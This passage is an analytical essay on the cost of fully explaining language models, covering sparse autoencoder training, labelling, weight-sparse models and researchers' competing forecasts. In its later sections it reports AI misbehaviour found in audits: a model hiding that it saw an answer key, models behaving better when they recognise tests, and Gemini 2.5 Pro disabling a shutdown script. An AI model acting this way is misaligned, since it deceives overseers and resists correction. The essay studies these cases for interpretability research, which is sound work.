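Later releases are bigger but still far from that size in every layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. The company trained over a trillion parameters for it and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Every layer has dictionaries of up to about 260,000 features, and four layers of each model also have one with about a million. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) added dictionaries for every layer of seven Alibaba models, with about 33,000 to 131,000 features per layer.

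For the imaginary model, an SAE with 34 million features has about 544 billion parameters, because each feature has 8,000 parameters in the encoder and 8,000 in the decoder. Training it on 10 billion tokens costs about $90,000. Training a hundred such SAEs costs about $9 million, half the cost of training the model itself.

Covering rare concepts would take much more computing. A dictionary would need about a billion features in use to cover concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's largest. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the text it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the number of features would then require four times the computing.

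Learning a billion features would take about 83 times as much text as learning 12 million. Even with no wasted entries, a dictionary that size would cost about $220 million for one layer and $22 billion for a hundred. The $22 billion is nearly 1,300 times the cost of training the model, so Anthropic's judgement looks right on these assumptions. A cheaper kind of SAE could change the result. Templeton and colleagues suggest using only part of the dictionary for each token, or learning rare features from less data.

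### Storing activations

An SAE trains on recorded activations, which take up far more storage than text. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports 100 terabytes for work on a small model, made up of 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each. Lieberum and colleagues needed about as much for 8 billion tokens at a single place in one layer of Gemma 2. They stored about 20 petabytes in total, and Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost $2.2 million a month.

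This is a large sum but not a serious obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

Training also requires the activations to be in random order, and shuffling them became a major problem at Anthropic. In the first version, every machine had to read all the data, which eventually took days. The engineers switched to a method that works in passes, each of which splits the task into shuffles a hundred times smaller. One pass can handle 100 gigabytes and four passes can handle 100 petabytes, so a million times more data requires only four times as much handling per piece. For shuffling, the cost view is right, because a known procedure works at any likely size and someone only has to pay for it.

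### Labelling features

Suppose a language model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature and writes a label of 50 tokens. Assume it costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which is in the range that developers have charged for capable models in recent years. One label costs

2,000 × $0.000002 + 50 × $0.00001 = $0.0045

Labelling 34 million features therefore costs about $153,000 for one layer and about $15 million for a hundred.

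This overstates the cost of labelling Anthropic's dictionary, because features that are never active ("dead" features) give the labeller nothing to read. Labelling the 12 million features in use costs about $54,000, or $5.4 million for a hundred layers. Dead features are avoidable, since *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all its dictionaries.

Human labelling would cost far more. At five minutes per feature and $30 an hour, labelling 12 million features in a single layer would cost $30 million and take about 500 working years.

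Rare features are also harder to label, because someone has to find examples of them first. Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for examples to display. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample that size. Collecting 20 examples of it would take about 20 billion tokens. Running the imaginary model on that much text would cost about $8,000, and the same run would provide examples for all the other features in every layer.

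### Linking features

Two layers with 34 million features each have about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of features, one from each layer. At a millionth of a dollar per pair, examining them all would cost over $1 billion. Counting only the 12 million features in use in each layer reduces the number of pairs to 1.44 × 10¹⁴ and the cost to $144 million. A model with 100 layers has 4,950 pairs of layers, so at $144 million each, the total would be about $700 billion.

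But the cost of examining a pair of features depends on what "examining" means. At the assumed rate, a millionth of a dollar buys half a token of reading, which is too little for any language model to analyze a pair. A chip, however, can calculate the direct weight between two features for far less than a millionth of a dollar.

| Work done for each pair | One pair of layers | All 4,950 pairs of layers |
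|---|---|---|
| Calculate the weight between the features | $6 | $32,000 |
| Anything that costs a millionth of a dollar | $144 million | $710 billion |
| Test an intervention on 100 tokens of text | $5.6 billion | $28 trillion |
| Have a language model write a description | $650 billion | $3,200 trillion |

Calculating every link is therefore cheap, but testing or describing every link is infeasible. It is also unnecessary, because most pairs never matter. If at most 300 features are active in each layer, a token involves at most 90,000 pairs. A sample of 100 million tokens then contains at most 9 × 10¹² different pairs, or 6 percent of the total, and probably far fewer because many will recur. At a millionth of a dollar each, these would cost at most $9 million. But considering only pairs that are active together would hide cases where one feature suppresses another, as a similar shortcut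 in circuit tracing does.

Cross-layer transcoders find features and the links between them at the same time, but they become expensive in deep models. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer need separate decoder weights for every later one (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). A 26-layer model needs 351 tables of decoder weights, and a 100-layer model needs 5,050. Computation would grow in the same way, but McDougall and colleagues used a program that skips inactive features, which keeps the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers. They still found these transcoders much more costly to train than single-layer ones and released them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

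Pairs are also the simplest case. If an effect depends on a particular combination of many features, the time needed to find it can grow exponentially with the number of features, beyond what any budget could cover.

### Checking labels written by AI systems

A hundred layers with 12 million features each would need 1.2 billion labels, so AI systems would have to write nearly all of them. McDougall and colleagues also used a model instead of human raters to assess the labels. The model is given a label and a shuffled list of texts, and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. If this takes as many tokens as writing the label, it doubles the cost of labelling.

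A model's grade of another model's work still has value, because the correct answers come from measured activations. But checking what a feature does also requires interventions. Testing each feature on 10,000 tokens this way costs about 0.4 cents, or $4.7 million for all 1.2 billion features. Someone still has to turn each label into a prediction and decide which outcomes would count against it.

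People can audit a random sample of the labels. If experts check 3,000 labels at $10 each and find no mistakes, they will have spent $30,000 and can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. That would still allow more than a million wrong labels. If the labelling model mislabels a rare kind of deception, the sample may well contain no example of it. A second AI system checking the labels could miss the same examples, particularly if its developers trained it on similar text.

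Money can pay for tests of labels on texts that someone has chosen, and for better estimates of how often the labels fail, but researchers still wouldn't know whether they had missed an important kind of test.

### The total

The table adds up these costs for the imaginary model. It assumes that every feature gets a label, a score and 10,000 tokens of intervention tests, but that the links are only calculated.

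| Item, for 100 layers | 12 million features in use per layer | A billion features in use per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionaries | $9 million | $22 billion |
| Storing the activations for a month | $0.6 million | $53 million |
| Writing labels | $5.4 million | $450 million |
| Scoring labels | $5.4 million | $450 million |
| Testing features by intervention | $4.7 million | $390 million |
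| Calculating links | $0.03 million | $220 million |
| Total | about $25 million | about $24 billion |

Any of the assumptions could be wrong by a large factor, and the totals exclude salaries and failed experiments. The gap between the totals matters more than their exact values. A coarse description costs somewhat more than training the model, while one that includes rare concepts costs over a thousand times as much. Nearly all of the larger cost is for training the dictionaries, so cheaper labels would hardly reduce it.

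### Falling prices and moving targets

Labelling has already become much cheaper. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. Labelling 12 million features would have cost about $760,000 at those prices, compared with $54,000 at the prices assumed here. GPT-5 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, cost 5 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. Labelling the same features with it would have cost about $1,400, though the labels would probably have been worse.

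AI agents may also take over some of the research. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT built an agent that designs and runs its own experiments on parts of vision models. Its descriptions were about as good as human experts', but it sometimes looked for evidence to confirm its first guess, so people still had to supervise it.

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested an agent on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent found the cause in 13 percent of single investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Spending more on the same procedure increased understanding in this case, which supports the cost view. But the successes could be counted only because researchers had planted the flaw.

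Developers keep replacing their models while researchers study them. Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and retired the model in July 2025. Gemma Scope 2 appeared nine months after Gemma 3. If a complete explanation took two years and developers replaced their models every year, each explanation would describe a model that most people had stopped using.

Some of the work carries over between related models. McDougall and colleagues adapted the dictionaries they had trained for the original versions of Gemma 3 to the chat versions. This worked because each chat version is a further-trained copy of the same network. A model trained from scratch has different parameters, so its developers would have to pay most of the costs again. Larger models also cost more to explain, since a wider residual stream makes every feature more expensive and more layers need more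 dictionaries.

### Paying during training

Developers can train a model that is easier to explain instead of explaining a finished one. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment with weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. They trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

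The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in words. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the quotation has to end.

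Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal over the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead the model, which is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers derived the error from the circuit before testing for it.

Gao and colleagues state that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Training the imaginary model would cost between $1.75 billion and $17.5 billion instead of $17.5 million, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. Part of the increase arises because chips are poor at skipping scattered zeros, so better hardware or software might reduce it.

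Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Language models have thousands of times as many, so the method may not work at that size even if developers decide that an understandable model is worth the penalty. The tasks they tested were also much simpler than most of what people use language models for.

Two extensions try to avoid most of the cost. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with small translators between the two models' activations, and reported promising but early results. In December 2025 Florent Draye and colleagues described a way to make only the attention sparse, after ordinary training. In models with up to a billion parameters, they removed more than 99 percent of the attention connections without making the models' predictions worse. This greatly simplifies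 how information moves between tokens, but the MLP layers remain just as hard to explain.

### Work that has no price

The total covers only work that has a known procedure. It leaves out choosing the right dictionary, which nobody can price because researchers have no agreed measure of whether a dictionary matches the features a model uses. It also leaves out turning billions of labels and links into an account of how a model writes a proof or comes to deceive someone, because no procedure exists for doing that. As Anthropic noted when it published its dictionaries, knowing which features a model has doesn't explain how it uses them.

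Discoveries can turn such problems into ordinary expenses. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet know how to handle features spread across several layers. Within a year, Anthropic had trained cross-layer transcoders, which partly solve this problem. Money became useful only after someone had worked out what to train, and researchers can now estimate what another transcoder would cost.

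Gemma 3 provides a partial test of the cost view. Google DeepMind has paid for dictionaries and transcoders for every layer, and anyone can download them, but nobody can yet fully explain even the smallest version of the model. The dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's largest, so a defender of the cost view can still argue that they are too coarse. But the team that built them doesn't seem to see larger dictionaries as the next step. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs and is more interested in using existing tools to investigate real problems, such as models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they compute.

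## What interpretability researchers expect

In October 2023, Anthropic came close to adopting the cost view when it announced the results of *Towards Monosemanticity*. It wrote that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

An expectation like this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it still counts because researchers know about failed attempts that nobody published, and other people can check the reasons they give. Anthropic gave three main reasons for its expectation. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret. Different models had largely the same features. Researchers could choose the number of features to get a coarse or a detailed view of the model.

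The engineering went well at first. Within seven months, Templeton and colleagues had extracted millions of features from a commercial model, and those features were easier to interpret than neurons. The other two reasons look weaker now, because SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features, and a larger dictionary can merge or absorb features instead of only adding detail. Anthropic's claim was also weaker than the cost view, since a scientific obstacle could still follow the engineering one.

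### Olah's five hurdles

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to start the field, listed several such obstacles in "The Next Five Hurdles," a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, but that researchers had since made a lot of progress on it.

| Hurdle | Difficulty | Would more of the same work overcome it? |
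|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries contain only some of a model's features | In principle, but perhaps at a hopeless price |
| Cross-layer superposition | The model spreads a feature over several layers | No, but a new method, the cross-layer transcoder, has partly solved it |
| Attention superposition | The model spreads a task over several attention heads | No, but newer methods explain some attention patterns |
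| Interference weights | Crowding creates meaningless connections between features | No |
| Zooming out | Explanations of many small parts have to become an account of the whole model | No |

Olah used San Francisco to illustrate how many features were missing. Anthropic's dictionary of 13 million features covered some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also discuss small coffee shops and street intersections. He assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. If the computing needed grows with the square of the number of features, as Templeton and colleagues' reasoning implies, finding a hundred times as many would take 10,000 times as much computing. Olah called the missing features "dark matter" and wrote that, without a breakthrough, the rarest may be effectively impossible to find. He thought a far more efficient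 kind of dictionary learning was possible but very uncertain.

In the example of three features in two neurons, A lowers the reading for B only because they share neurons. Connections like this are called interference weights. In a language model, researchers have to separate millions of them from the connections the model uses. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers wrote in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that whether people can ignore interference weights may be "the pivotal question" for explaining a model's mechanisms as a whole.

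Olah was still optimistic because few people had worked on these problems and researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had held up much of the other work. The partial progress on layers and attention supports his optimism. But four of the five hurdles on his list required a new idea, which is evidence against the view that mainly engineering remained.

### Amodei's target for 2027

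In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that researchers would have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wrote that Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems".

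Amodei based this on the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the first circuits, and an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. He also acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that researchers had found only a few of what he expected to be millions of circuits.

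Both predictions could come true even if the cost view is false. Doctors find brain tumours with MRI scanners without being able to explain how the brain works, and researchers could likewise find a problem by scanning a model without being able to explain how the model works.

By October 2026, Anthropic was using these tools to examine new models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 blog overview, describes their part in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During one task, the model accidentally came across the answer key, then gave the correct answer with low confidence. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, produced text saying that high confidence would "look suspicious". The answer alone would not have revealed this problem, although the description could be wrong.

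Other results from the same audit were unexpected or hard to interpret. The researchers found features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when Mythos took overly aggressive actions. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it should not do. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody could tell whether this had removed 1 percent of that awareness or all of it.

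These cases show progress towards detecting some problems, but Anthropic's target was to detect most of them. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, and Amodei didn't explain how anyone would count them. Researchers can count flaws that they plant in a model. When Anthropic tested investigating agents on planted flaws in July 2025, the agents were a long way from detecting them reliably, but those tests are too old and too narrow to settle whether Anthropic will meet its target.

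Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that pay more for decisions with explanations. The 2023 announcement had also called safety and reliability essential for adoption by businesses. Amodei also cited the need for more time as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to give more weight to test results than to his confidence, though they don't make his forecast wrong.

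### Google DeepMind's retreat

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and led the analysis of modular addition, has publicly become less optimistic. In 2023 he, Gurnee and their co-authors expected that people would be able to interpret networks fully. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, recorded in July 2025, Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's new position as the view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda said that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

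His team had announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAEs lower priority, after they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's wider change of direction that December. The team had made its SAEs more accurate at a given level of sparsity, but could not say what an error of a particular size meant or how small the error had to be.

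Most of the obstacles the team lists are not about cost. Models spread features across layers, compensate when researchers delete a part, and now reason at length and use tools. Feature dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. The only obstacle plainly about cost is that models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

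The team generally thinks that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest.

Nanda's team now chooses a practical goal, finds a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of prompts to calculate a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders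 did no better than this simple method.

In another case, Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish its tasks and the other to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always allowed the shutdown. They explained and corrected the behaviour without examining any activations.

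Google DeepMind's team concedes that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering, but says it can't rule out achieving that goal with more time and investment. Its decision is therefore only weak evidence that full explanation is impossible, though it counts against the idea that larger dictionaries alone would be enough.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. Outsiders can't check this, but people outside AI companies had already recommended a similar approach.

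### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from present ones.

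Gao's best argument is that progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and they left the MLP layers unexplained. The weight-sparse models of 2025 do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

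Gao also proposes stricter tests, such as replacing a model's activations with ones calculated from the explanations and checking whether the model still performs as well. He reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. He thinks this gives the field a clear direction for improvement, but it also shows how far away a full explanation is. His next goal is a fully interpretable model with the abilities of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, though he says that fully understanding networks might not be possible.

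The first reply in the discussion was that no human could hold in mind all the detail a model takes in from the world. Even someone with unlimited time to answer one question would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model made the answer wrong. This objection is strong if a single person has to understand the explanation, but weaker if many people and programs can check it in parts.

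Another participant thought a research programme should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of work by AI systems. By that standard, opacity is again partly a cost problem, but the money would go to research, whose price is unpredictable, instead of to larger dictionaries.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against it

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the whole programme. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Their most direct argument is that if a paragraph could capture an advanced model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the terabytes that the model's parameters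 take up. A short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

But an explanation can be longer than a paragraph. A team could together check a thousand long books, which take up about a gigabyte, or a thousandth of a terabyte. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. An explanation that leaves them out would fail Gao's strict tests, but no current explanation passes those tests.

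Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record in their AI Frontiers article, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A team at DeepMind spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, and the parts the team identified worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

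That went too far even in 2025, since Google DeepMind's team shares the critics' doubts about full reverse engineering but still credits the field with several useful discoveries. The critics recommend studying and adjusting broad patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. The result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this approach, because a single direction was enough. But such directions can miss unusual cases too, as Aghzal and colleagues found with their probe for invalid actions.

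Hendrycks's forecast has proved more accurate so far than Anthropic's 2023 forecast. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone who is evidently Hendrycks wrote that he had left interpretability out of a list of machine learning safety problems years earlier because he doubted it, and that Google DeepMind's change of direction was "entirely foreseeable". But the forecast was about whether the research would succeed, and a field can fail for a decade because it lacks a method that someone later finds.

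### Facts and standards

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a common position. Its 29 authors include Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, several universities and smaller organisations. They write that the field has "considerable distance to cover" and needs both wider use of its present methods and better ones. They also say that current ways of dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Researchers have an interest in describing their field's problems as worth funding, but less reason to admit that its basic methods are unsound.

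Their definition of understanding is compatible with both Nanda's and Gao's views. They write that someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires something close to Gao's full explanation, but one direction may be enough for a practical goal such as stopping a model from recognising tests.

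In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that ordinary testing misses, and they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Goodfire is more optimistic, which is unsurprising for an interpretability company. *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box.

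The disagreement is partly about facts. Google DeepMind's team sees a long tail of messy rules in large models, while Gao hopes to find recurring patterns that make each new model easier to explain. They also disagree about whether the work on sparse models can be extended to existing ones. An interpretable model with GPT-1's abilities would be good evidence for Gao's view, and repeated failure to build one would be evidence against it.

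The remaining disagreement is about how much explanation is enough. Amodei wants to detect most problems, Nanda wants tools that help with particular ones, and Gao wants to know how the whole network works. The first person to reply to Gao liked most of the ambitious projects and suspected that the two of them agreed on most of what researchers should do next. But a company deciding whether to release a model still has to choose how much understanding to require.
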